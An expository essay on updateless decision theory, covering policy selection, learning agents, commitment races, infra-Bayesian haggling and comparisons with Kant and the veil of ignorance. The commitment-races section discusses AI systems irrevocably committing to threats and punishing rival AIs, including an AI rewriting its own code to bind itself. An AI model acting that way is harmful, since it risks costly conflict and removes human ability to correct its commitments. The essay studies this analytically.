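Greater computing power helps an agent find proofs, but it can also leave the agent worse off. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has less computing power than the agent but can still reason reliably about the agent's program. The agent can simulate the predictor and learn whether the opaque box is full. It then treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty.

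The agent in this problem learned the prediction by thinking, not by looking in the box, so ignoring its observations when it judges policies doesn't help. It would also have to disregard some of its own conclusions. Researchers call this logical updatelessness, and Demski and Garrabrant list it as a major open problem.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game between a person and a UDT agent that can simulate the person. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise both get nothing. The person knows that the agent is a good predictor and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, because anything higher would earn it nothing. The person gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the agent is the better reasoner. This resembles the commitment races among agents.

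*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes that the agent choose its policy before thinking for long. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy. It then lets the inductor run much longer and feeds the later beliefs into the policy, which returns an action. The later beliefs have the same role as observations in UDT1.1.

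This approach succeeds against the simulated predictor. When the agent chooses its policy, it doesn't yet know what the predictor will conclude, but it expects the predictor to work out which policy it has chosen, so one-boxing looks better. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box, the agent can even choose to one-box only slightly more than 95% of the time.

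The agent has to stop calculating and choose its policy at the right moment, however. Suppose Omega in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with the usual stakes of $100 and $10,000. If the agent gives probability *p* to the digit that means it must pay, a policy of paying is worth $10,000(1 − *p*) − $100*p*. This is positive until *p* reaches about 99%, so an agent that has calculated the digit before choosing its policy will refuse to pay. But an agent that chooses too early may not understand Omega's program. It might think there is a 40% chance that Omega is like No-mega, who gives $10,000 to those who would refuse.

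| When the agent chooses its policy | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Too early:** 40% chance that Omega rewards refusal | $2,970 | $4,000 | Refuse |
| **In between:** understands Omega, 50% on each digit | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| **Too late:** 99.9% sure that it must pay | −$89.90 | $0 | Refuse |

Sometimes the agent would have to choose before it knew that it existed. Demski imagines someone who builds an agent to plant flowers but runs it only after checking that it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses its policy after inferring that it exists, it has no reason to plant anything.

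Demski calls the proposal a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on when to stop. According to a reply under his post, an AI that chooses too early could hand control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that chooses too late could miss the chance to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does. The stopping time also matters for shared rules, because two agents could run the same inductor, stop it at different times and settle on different policies.

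Stopping early doesn't solve every problem either. In Troll Bridge, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only when exploring, so crossing really would lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, and it stops crossing except to explore. Stopping the inductor sooner delays the proof, but the agent still finds it eventually as it gets more time to think.

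Demski concludes from these cases that people who invent a decision problem can see what depends on the agent's choice, because they can imagine putting a different agent in its place, but the agent can't do this from inside the problem. It can only consider how things look at various stages of its own thinking, and Demski doubts that any of those stages is the correct one to judge from. If so, what logically depends on the agent's choice is partly determined by how much the agent has worked out.

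### Learning from one's own choices

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues replace proofs with learning. An ordinary learning agent updates the probabilities of hypotheses about its environment as it observes things. Their agent has hypotheses about whole universes, including its own behavior. It therefore treats each of its actions as evidence about which universe it is in, and so about how similar players will behave.

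This agent is unsure what its own policy is, so it can suppose "I cooperate" without contradiction. This is close to what Schwarz suggested. The agent isn't updateless, but Meulemans and colleagues present their theory as a way to get the cooperation FDT aims for without using logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions that contradict mathematics.

In their example, two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma many times, each caring only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. The agents don't know they are identical. Each assigns prior probability *α* to the other having the same policy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same set of possibilities.

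Let *q* be the agent's current probability that the other is a copy. Cooperating instead of defecting raises the probability that the other cooperates by *q*. This adds 2*q* to the agent's expected payoff, and the act of cooperating subtracts 1, so the agent cooperates once *q* is above 1/2.

Since the agents are identical, they make the same move in every round. Let *m* be the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. If the other is a copy, a single draw accounts for both players' moves. If it isn't, two separate draws both happened to defect every time. After a run of mutual defections, the probability that the other is a copy is therefore

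*q* = *α* / (*α* + (1 − *α*)*m*).

Suppose *α* is 10% and *m* halves with each of the first four rounds.

| Mutual defections so far | *m* | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 1/2 | 18% | Defect |
| 2 | 1/4 | 31% | Defect |
| 3 | 1/8 | 47% | Defect |
| 4 | 1/16 | 64% | Cooperate |

The agents cooperate from the fifth round onwards, without having seen any code or exchanged a message. But some possible policies defect forever, so *m* never falls to zero. If *m* levelled off at 5%, agents whose *α* was below about 4.8% would defect forever, even though they were exact copies. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high *α* on the same grounds as before, that universes with similar agents are simpler to describe, but this is little help in judging a particular stranger.

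Meulemans and colleagues' general theorem covers repeated games in which the players see each other's moves. If each agent gives some probability to the universe it is actually in and never rules out any of its own actions, the agents' predictions become accurate, and each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs. The researchers also prove that a predictor meeting the first condition exists, which is difficult because the predictor has to cover universes containing agents that use it. But no computer could run these ideal agents, and their agreement about one another comes partly from having to consult the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can.

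The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agents have accurate beliefs about actions they never take. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in more general environments, any set of deterministic policies can be an equilibrium of this kind if the agents have suitable beliefs. For example, an agent could be convinced that cooperating would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. It would then never cooperate, so it would never find out that it was wrong. The five-and-ten agent was stuck in the same way. As an agent becomes nearly certain of its own policy, its view of the alternatives depends on universes that it considers extremely unlikely, as with the agent that acts well only when cosmic rays hit it.

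### Agents without source code

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai says that UDT assumes an agent has its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols. This makes the relationship between its decision and someone else's a well-defined, though hard, mathematical question. People don't have their own source code, and Dai asks how they should reason about such relationships.

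One reply to Dai suggests that people may unconsciously have something like this access, through an intuitive sense of which minds count as "you". That is possible, but the feeling could easily come from friendship or a similar background instead of similar reasoning. Hofstadter expected his friends to reason as he did, and several of them defected.

Nate Soares argues in *notes on can you control the past* that two people's decisions can be linked even if only part of their reasoning is similar. He imagines Omicron, a weaker predictor than Omega, who can easily tell whether you will take one box but can't foresee everything you do. The procedure you use on a simple problem could well be running elsewhere, even though nobody else has your memories and experiences. This suggests that people's decisions are most closely linked on problems simple enough for many of them to solve in the same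 way.

People can also learn from past choices, as Meulemans and colleagues' agents do. If you and a colleague have often faced similar dilemmas separately and nearly always chosen alike, that is some evidence that you reason alike. But you may both have been following a local custom, in which case you can't infer from the record what your colleague would do if you decided to depart from the custom. General statistics are even less useful. Giving is worthwhile only if the other player is sufficiently more likely to give when you do, and you can't work out that difference from the overall rate of cooperation in one-shot games.

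## What happens when the agents differ?

An agent that could read everyone else's source code might still find that the others have different priors, follow different decision theories or want different things. The conditions for convergence then fail, and even agents that never make a mistake can end up with different rules.

### Different priors

Suppose two agents follow UDT1.1 perfectly, and Omega asks each of them for $100 after it loses a coin toss. As in the version with a digit of pi, paying is the better policy only if the branch with the $10,000 prize has a prior probability above 1/101, or just under 1%. An agent that gives that branch a prior of 50% therefore pays, while one that gives it 0.5% refuses, because under that prior a policy of paying has an expected value of −$49.50.

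Collecting evidence doesn't help these agents settle their disagreement, though it often does for people who start with different probabilities. Both agents can see how the coin landed and agree about it, but neither uses the result to change the weights by which it judges policies. Neither has made an error that the other could point out.

The disagreement doesn't extend to problems like the urn, where updating makes no difference. If the two agents started with different guesses about the balls, their predictions would normally grow closer as they drew more balls. The priors also don't have to match exactly, since any two agents that give the winning branch a prior probability above 1/101 will both pay Omega.

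Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, describes a case where the disagreement never ends. Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 and explains that it is still using the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week to an agent it expected to pay. Costs and prizes grow in proportion, so an updateless agent that pays once keeps paying. After a hundred weeks, the agent that started at 50% has paid $10,000 and the one that started at 0.5% has paid nothing. Demski suspects that many people who would gladly pay the first time would feel foolish by then.

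Demski also doubts that a realistic agent's prior would match the problem it faces. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior includes strange worlds that, like No-mega's, reward agents for refusing. In Demski's example, an agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to live on Earth or in Lizard World, where the lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the reward is worth more than the $4,950 that a policy of paying Omega gains on average, the agent refuses to pay on Earth. Two agents could therefore agree about everything they have seen and still follow different rules, because only one agent's prior included Lizard World.

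### Different decision theories

Dai poses a puzzle about mixed populations in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Suppose two agents play the giving game, chosen at random from a group of two UDT agents and one CDT agent. Everyone knows the make-up of the group, but the UDT agents can't tell which of the others follows CDT.

A UDT agent is equally likely to face the other UDT agent or the CDT agent. If the UDT agents give, each gets 2 against the other and −1 against the CDT agent, for an average of 0.5. They would get nothing by keeping, so they give. The CDT agent keeps and gets 3 from either of them. If it adopted UDT, all three would give and it would get only 2.

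| | Each UDT agent's average | The third agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| **Third agent follows CDT, UDT agents give** | 0.5 | 3 |
| **Third agent follows CDT, UDT agents keep** | 0 | 0 |
| **Third agent adopts UDT, all give** | 2 | 2 |

One of the main arguments for UDT is that even CDT agents would often want to become more like UDT agents, for instance before a predictor examines them. Dai thinks the puzzle removes this argument, because the CDT agent in it has good reason to stay as it is.

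A CDT agent's reason to adopt UDT depends on how many others already have. With one UDT agent and two CDT agents, the UDT agent can only meet CDT agents, so everyone keeps and gets nothing. If one of the CDT agents adopted UDT, the game would become the one in the table's first row, and that agent would average 0.5. The second agent to adopt UDT therefore gains from doing so, but the third loses.

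A UDT agent has no incentive to become a CDT agent. Dai argues that it would expect the other UDT agents to make the same change, since they reason as it does. Everyone would then keep, and it would get 0 instead of 0.5.

Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Dai, doesn't consider this a serious problem for UDT. He says you always have an advantage when others think their choices are linked to yours and you know they aren't, just as you do when you can cheat and everyone else thinks they can't. When another commenter attributed the CDT agent's success to trickery, Dai answered that nobody in the puzzle is fooled. The UDT agents know that one of the three follows CDT, and they assign the right probability to meeting it.

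The CDT agent's advantage depends on anonymity. If the UDT agents could recognize it, they would keep when they met it and give to each other, averaging 1, while it got nothing. It would then do better to convert to UDT. Kokotajlo's comparison with cheating still holds, since an anonymous cheat can benefit even if everyone knows that there is a cheat among them. But the comparison explains the CDT agent's advantage without giving the agent a reason to change.

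Another reply to Dai attributes the result to group size. Suppose two groups can each coordinate internally and care only about their own members. In the giving game, a group does better by giving if more than a third of each member's possible partners belong to the same group. With seven agents in one group and three in the other, a member of the larger group meets a fellow member two thirds of the time, so that group gives and averages 1, while a member of the smaller group meets a fellow member only two ninths of the time, so that group keeps and averages 2.33.

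Dai objects that UDT agents don't care about one another's welfare in this way, and that a lone UDT agent among CDT agents has no such advantage. Both objections are fair, but the arithmetic shows that an agent that differs from the rest can benefit without following CDT. One commenter suggests that a UDT agent whose code differed slightly from the others' might defect too. Dai hopes that UDT agents would still be linked despite such differences, and even large ones, because otherwise their cooperation would have little practical importance.

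Vanessa Kosoy, who studies agents through the mathematics of learning, argues that no decision theory could do best in every population. For example, two cars are driving towards each other, and each driver can swerve or go straight. If one driver is a rock, which can't swerve, any sensible agent in the other car will. If an ideal theory settled every game, two of its followers would have to end up in a symmetric outcome, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. A rock would do better against a follower than another follower would, because the follower would always swerve for the rock.

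Dai answers that a rock isn't a decision theory. The puzzle is about a reasoning agent that considers adopting UDT and has a good reason not to.

### Different goals and the race to commit

Kosoy's driving game is what game theorists call chicken. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but a crash is by far the worst result for both. In the table, your payoff comes first.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
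|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **You go straight** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Exact copies that know they are copies both swerve, because if both go straight with probability *d*, each gets −0.5 − 9.5*d*² on average, which is highest when *d* = 0. Drivers risk a crash if each thinks that committing first will make the other swerve.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Between two such agents, the first to commit itself irrevocably wins, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Which agent is "first" depends on how much each has learned or worked out about the other when it commits, not necessarily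 on clock time. According to Kokotajlo, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so these agents have a strong incentive to do it as early as possible.

The problem is that the earlier an agent commits, the less it knows. Suppose you can commit to going straight now, or wait and find that the other driver has done so, in which case you swerve and get −1. If you think the other driver has a probability *q* of committing at the same moment, committing has an expected value of −10*q*, which is better than −1 when *q* is below 10%. Two drivers who each put *q* at 5% will both commit, each expecting −0.5, and crash.

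Agents that are trying to be fair can also end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to resist and punish bullies but define bullying differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

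These standards can conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob get nothing unless they agree. Bob can have up to 60 as long as Ann takes no more than 30, and each further unit for Ann reduces Bob's share by two. The Nash solution gives Ann 30 and Bob 60, for a product of 1,800. The most either could get is 60, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 40 each. If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and Bob to the Nash standard, she considers his demand for 60 bullying, and he thinks the same of her demand for 40. Each is then bound to punish the other, although either standard would have left both of them better off than a fight.

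Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might not avoid this. They would all benefit from thinking longer before committing themselves, but each has a reason to commit before it has done that thinking. People seldom carry out ruinous threats, but they can't easily bind themselves to do so, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to study them.

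A commenter under Dai's post suggests a way for agents with different goals to avoid such fights. In the commenter's example, an agent has just woken up and hasn't yet looked at the world or at its own utility function, which is in a sealed envelope. It could commit to cooperating with every other agent that wakes up in the same position and notices that it has this choice. Such agents would be updateless about their goals as well as their observations. But unless they had similar priors about what the envelopes contain, they could still disagree about which acts count as cooperating.

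### Can updateless agents avoid the race?

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, doubts that being updateless will solve this, even for AI systems far more intelligent than people. An agent has to decide how its actions will depend on what it learns about others. If it swerves in response to the other driver's commitment, it avoids a crash but lets the other driver exploit it. If it ignores the commitment, nobody can exploit it, but it may crash. Soto argues that no rule settles this choice for every prior, so updateless agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash.

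Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updateless agents don't refuse to learn, and that learning something should never hurt them unless another agent deliberately punishes them for it. Soto agrees, but replies that although an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid seeing the other driver's commitment, its prior still has to determine whether it swerves on seeing one. I think this reply succeeds, since two agents can have opposite policies for responding to a commitment without either of them avoiding information.

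Another commenter proposes that agents ignore their observations when judging policies but use everything they work out by thinking. Such an agent never has a reason to stop thinking, which removes much of the pressure to commit early. It would refuse to pay Omega if Omega used a digit of pi that the agent had already calculated. The commenter accepts this loss. Soto replies that the approach works well if everyone follows it, but that some agents may see an advantage in committing before they have thought things through.

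A third suggestion is to make bullies do worse than they would by coordinating with you. If the other driver has committed to going straight, you go straight too, with a probability *r* just high enough to achieve this. With the payoffs above, the other driver gets −0.5 if you both swerve and −10*r* if it commits, so any *r* above 5% is enough. At 6%, the policy lowers your own payoff against a committed driver from −1 to −1.54. That is a modest loss if the policy deters most bullies. But Soto points out that it deters only those who take it into account before they commit, and that the other driver may have a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own.

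Soto also questions whether greater intelligence would help. As a Go program improves, it beats people more easily, but not copies of itself. Likewise, more intelligent agents may find better ways both to coordinate and to get a larger share. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, takes the opposite view, arguing that stubborn agents gain no power in deals between agents that only reason about each other. If more intelligent beings built a stubborn agent to win such a deal, the others would deal with its makers instead. This removes one way to win a race, but two equally capable makers would still need a way to divide the gains.

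### Revising the prior

If early commitments are dangerous because agents make them in ignorance, letting agents reconsider might help. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, study agents that haven't thought of some possibilities. A closed-minded agent sticks to its policy when a new possibility occurs to it. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given the possibilities it now knows about, and follows the policy that prior would have recommended. It still doesn't update on its observations in the usual way.

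In their example, Alice plays chicken against a predictor who moves first but knows her policy. If she would go straight whatever the predictor does, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve on seeing the predictor go straight, a normal predictor goes straight and she gets −1. So she adopts the policy of always going straight. She hasn't considered that the predictor might be crazy and go straight no matter what.

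Now the predictor goes straight, and the possibility occurs to her. Suppose she decides she should have given it a prior probability of 50%.

| Alice's policy if the predictor goes straight | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go straight** | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| **Swerve** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An open-minded Alice swerves, as she would whenever her revised prior for a crazy predictor was above 10%. But a normal predictor can foresee this and go straight to make her consider that it might be crazy. Macé and colleagues define another version of open-mindedness, in which an agent doesn't revise its policy if others could exploit the revision. Under that version, Alice would go straight and crash into any crazy predictor she met. They prefer the first version, even though it is sometimes exploitable, because it does better by the prior that Alice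 now thinks she should have had.

Soto thinks open-mindedness doesn't remove the underlying trade-off, since an agent still has to decide which revisions to allow. A commenter replies that an open-minded agent can stop revising if it knows a specific reason why further revisions would do harm, and that expecting harm without such a reason would be arbitrary. For shared rules, open-mindedness helps if the agents come to consider the same possibilities and agree on how to set a prior over them. In a comment on Demski's post, one of the people who proposed open-mindedness says that open-minded agents may also revise their priors by reflecting on the principles for choosing one. Agents who reflected well might agree on those principles, but the proposal doesn't guarantee that they would.

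Demski considers a stronger requirement, "eventual learning", under which the agent judges policies by a prior that lags behind its evidence but eventually incorporates every observation. Both agents in the weekly mugging would then end up refusing to pay. They would agree again, but the one that started at 50% would have given up the policy that was best by its original prior. Demski doesn't fully endorse the requirement and uses it mainly to show that UDT can conflict with learning.

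*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) offers a more concrete proposal. Suppose an AI starts out thinking it equally likely that people value puppies or rainbows, and will soon find out which. In each of the two possible universes, it can make either. People want whichever they value in both universes. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and a universe of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Always making rainbows is worth either 200 or 0, which averages 100. Making whatever people turn out to value is worth either 100 or 90, which averages 95. An AI following UDT therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

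Demski would treat the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. Each can fall back on what it would get from an AI that updated, and the AI looks for the policy with the largest product of gains over these fallbacks. Always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis worse off than its fallback, so the AI makes puppies if people want puppies. One commenter thinks rainbows are the right answer if people really care about both universes equally. Demski acknowledges that the method can't improve on the fallbacks when two hypotheses are exactly opposed about what people want, because any gain for one is a loss for the other.

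### Haggling

Kosoy's proposal has separate agents negotiate without exchanging offers. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning she helped develop, in which a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified without assigning probabilities to them. The agent judges a policy by the worst result the hypothesis allows. Incomplete hypotheses matter in games because an agent can't completely model other agents as complex as itself.

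In a repeated game, such an agent starts with its most optimistic hypotheses, the ones that would guarantee it the highest payoff, and abandons them as they fail. In effect, it demands the best payoff in the game and gradually lowers its demand. Once a group of agents can secure all its members' demands through its own actions, it locks in those actions. The others keep lowering their demands until they can do the same.

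In the giving game, both players start by demanding 3. If they lower their demands at the same speed, they reach 2 together, which they can secure by both giving. If Bob lowers his demand faster, he might be down to 0.5 when Ann still wants 2.5. They can meet both demands if Bob always gives and Ann gives half the time. But if Bob reaches 0 before Ann has come down to about 2.67, no arrangement satisfies both of them. Bob can get 0 on his own by keeping, so he commits to keeping, and Ann gets 0 too.

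The same process gives an answer to Dai's puzzle. If two of the three agents lower their demands quickly and at the same speed, their demands reach 0.5 together. They can each secure that much by giving, whatever the third agent does. The third agent, which has hardly lowered its demand, keeps and gets 3. The table lists the outcomes Kosoy expects.

| Game | Identical or very similar agents | Unlike agents |
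|---|---|---|
| **Two-player prisoner's dilemma** | Both cooperate | One cooperates and the other does so some of the time, or both defect |
| **Dai's three-player game** | All cooperate | All cooperate, two cooperate and one defects, or all defect |

Kosoy first claimed that these agents always reach Pareto-efficient outcomes, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. She withdrew the claim later in the same discussion. Two agents that lower their demands at very different speeds can fail to reach a Pareto-efficient outcome. With three or more players, even identical agents can fail in some games, because different coalitions may form. She still claims that every agent gets at least what it could have guaranteed itself alone, and that if one outcome is best for everyone, the agents will find it.

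She also argues that a CDT agent would have no reason to avoid becoming a haggler. In Dai's game, it could become one that lowers its demand slowly and do no worse than before. But Kosoy notes that if all the agents can choose how stubbornly to haggle, they are again playing something like chicken, where haggling slowly is like driving straight. They would still be racing to commit, now to a slow haggling speed.

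Dai found this plausible if the mathematics works out, but wanted to know how an agent should choose its prior, which affects how fast the agent lowers its demands. Kosoy thinks that choice is subjective, because each prior does best in the worlds to which it assigns high probability. Dai had already said such an answer would be unsatisfying, and still considered most of the problems in the original post far from solved.

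*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a later write-up that expands a draft by Kosoy, claims more cautiously that two players typically, but not always, reach a Pareto-efficient outcome. It describes the argument as an informal sketch.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working infra-Bayesian learner for simple problems. In a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10, the learner took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. The researchers gave it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it did not need to learn anything.

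They also had it choose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which paid out more often but in risky worlds could also make the player lose 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian learner that started out 99% confident its world was safe had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian learner. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian learner's caution typically left it 39.6 points short of the best possible play, while a Bayesian learner with an accurate prior fell only 0.4 short. Each experiment had a single learner, so none of them tested whether two such agents would reach cooperation by bargaining.

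## Are the shared rules moral rules?

The players in the earlier examples want payoffs only for themselves, yet some of their rules look like ordinary decency. The second player in the giving game returns a gift it has already received, and the player picked by the coin pays to help someone who has no decision left to make. Two burglars who reasoned alike could reach a rule for dividing their loot in the same way. Several philosophers and economists have tried to derive morality from a choice of roughly this kind, and each attempt partly agrees with UDT.

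### Kant's universal law

Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative is the rule that you should act only on principles you could will everyone to follow. One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he won't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and he couldn't get the loan. He therefore can't will everyone to follow his principle, so he may not act on it.

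A UDT agent also considers what would happen if others chose as it does, but it counts only the agents whose choices depend on its own. Suppose a loan is worth 10 to a borrower who never repays and 6 to one who does. Lenders can foresee the default rate and won't lend if it will exceed 20%. If the policies of 30% of borrowers are linked to the agent's and the rest always repay, a policy of defaulting would stop all lending and be worth 0, so the agent repays. If only 5% are linked, lending continues and defaulting is worth 10, so the agent defaults. Kant's borrower can't use this excuse, because he has to consider what would happen if everyone defaulted, however unlikely that is.

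Kant also argued that you must not lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. A UDT agent can compare "never lie" with "never lie except to murderers" and pick whichever has the higher expected utility. It would choose the strict rule only if allowing the exception lowered expected utility overall, for instance because nobody could then trust its word in an emergency.

Universalizing a principle doesn't settle what to value. An agent that wants paperclips can will that everyone make them. Kant thought that morality binds people whatever they want, and that it forbids treating a person merely as a means. UDT makes neither claim, since its recommendations depend entirely on the agent's utility function.

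Gary Drescher tried to derive Kant's ethics from self-interest in *Good and Real*. As Clark explains in a 2006 review, Drescher thinks an act can be a means to something it doesn't cause, through what he calls a subjunctive link. It can then be rational to act for the sake of something that already exists, such as the million in Newcomb's box. Players who recognize such a link in the prisoner's dilemma will cooperate, and Drescher generalizes this into a rational basis for the categorical imperative and the golden rule.

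Clark admits that the link wasn't clear to him on a first reading. Other readers have complained that it behaves so much like causation that they can't see why it should count for more than a correlation. The step from Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma is also open to doubt. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is accurate by definition, but a player in the prisoner's dilemma would profit from finding a reason to defect that the other player has missed, so both players have a motive to break the link. One answer is that looking for such a reason is already a kind of defection, and that a similar opponent will be looking too. This seems right for near-copies, but the golden rule is supposed to cover people who reason nothing like you, and even infants, whose behaviour towards you has no logical link to your choice.

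An agent that pays Omega $100 after heads gains nothing by it, much like someone who keeps a promise at a loss. Another way to bring UDT closer to Kant, then, is to regard the agent as a deontologist, who judges acts by rules instead of results. On this reading, the agent cares only whether its act gets the highest score from a fixed function it has had from the start, and doesn't care about worlds that never came about. It is content after paying because it did the right thing.

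But this reading fits any agent. A machine that always picks the first item on a menu would also be doing right by its own fixed function, and an agent with cruel preferences could meet this standard as well as one with kind preferences. A UDT agent's function also weighs results in possible worlds, which makes UDT look more like rule consequentialism, the view that acts are right if they follow the rules with the best results. However, rule consequentialists usually count everyone's good, while a UDT agent counts whatever it happens to value.

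### The veil of ignorance

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls proposed judging social rules as if you didn't know who you were going to be. Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) derives most of this idea from counterfactual mugging. In its example, a poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich, and that before the decision, the poor person had resolved to give to the other if their positions were reversed, provided the other would have done the same. The rich person is then in the same position as someone whom Omega asks for money after the coin lands heads. Alexander notes two complications, which are whether the poor person can predict the rich one's thoughts and whether the poor person really made the resolution before knowing they were poor.

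UDT removes part of the second complication, because an updateless agent doesn't need an actual resolution. But UDT doesn't always lead to the same rule as a veil of ignorance. Suppose Ann and Bob own neighbouring fields by a river and can both work on a flood wall. Each hour of work by either of them is worth 1 to Ann and 9 to Bob, whose field is lower. The effort of working *h* hours lowers a person's utility by *h*²/2, so each hour is more tiring than the one before.

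| Rule | Ann's hours | Bob's hours | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each does what is best for themselves** | 1 | 9 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 29.5 |
| **Highest average payoff** | 10 | 10 | −30 | 130 | 50 |
| **Highest payoff for the worse-off person** | 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and maximizes expected utility, which selects the second rule. An extra hour is worth 10 to the two of them together, so both should work until the next hour would cost 10. Rawls's parties don't assign probabilities to positions. They use maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcome, and in this example maximin selects the third rule. (Rawls meant it for the basic institutions of a society, not for neighbours sharing a job.)

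The two may disagree less than this table suggests. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, point out that Rawls offered maximin as a rule of thumb for special conditions. One such condition is that the parties care very little about anything above the minimum they can be sure of. Maximizing expected utility would plausibly lead such people to the same choice.

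UDT is closer to Harsanyi. If a fair coin had decided who got the lower field, and Ann and Bob knew that their policies were linked, the second rule would have an expected value of 50 for each of them under the prior. Ann would then work her ten hours and end up with −30, just as an updateless agent pays Omega.

UDT no longer matches Harsanyi's view when the chances are unequal. Suppose the coin was biased and Ann had a 90% chance of getting the upper field. The second rule is then worth 0.9 × (−30) + 0.1 × 130 = −14 to her, while the first is worth 13.5. She prefers the second rule only if her chance of getting the upper field was below about 67%. Harsanyi would still have her count both positions equally, because he thinks assuming equal chances is part of judging morally. If Ann's family has always owned the upper field and her prior reflects that, UDT gives her no reason to accept the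 second rule.

Declining to condition on what you have observed is different from declining to condition on who you are. Updateless Ann averages over the worlds she might have been in, but in each of them she asks what is good for Ann. Behind a veil of ignorance, she would ask what is good for whoever she turns out to be, which gives Bob's interests as much weight as her own. Rawls hid this information for a moral reason, to cancel the effects of chance that set people against one another. Gustafsson and Mogensen note that he admitted designing the choice to produce the result he wanted. A UDT agent has no similar justification for adjusting its prior.

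### Values that refer to oneself

Indexical values are preferences that refer to oneself, such as caring more about this copy than about an identical one. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai says that the form of UDT's utility function excludes them. The function scores complete histories of worlds, so it can give a high value to those in which the person born at a certain time and place gets a vaccine, but it cannot express "I get the vaccine". A UDT agent can favour one copy over another only if it specifies beforehand which copy that is.

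Indexical values make an agent dynamically inconsistent. A comment under Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* gives the example of an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the 2 units, but afterwards the copy is an egoist too and takes the 1 unit for itself.

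Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends only on its own perceptions.
- Its utility depends on the state of the world, and its utility function has contained a detailed description of the agent from the beginning.
- It starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

The first and third agents refuse to pay Omega and would want to change themselves. The second is stable, but people aren't born with descriptions of themselves in their heads. Dai suggests that people may be agents of the first or third kind, or may once have been and have since turned themselves into the second kind.

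One reply is that people can point to themselves without needing a description, much as an address in a computer's memory refers to whatever that computer holds there. This explains how selfishness could work in a person who will never have a copy. But each of two copies would point to itself, so the egoist's problem would return.

In the discussion of UDT's puzzles, Vanessa Kosoy argues that it is always sensible to commit beforehand to caring about your copies, and irrational not to. Kosoy compares the failure to commit to the conflict between the present and future selves of someone who discounts the future inconsistently. This is a good answer for copies, since they all come from one person who could have made the commitment, but Ann and Bob were never one person.

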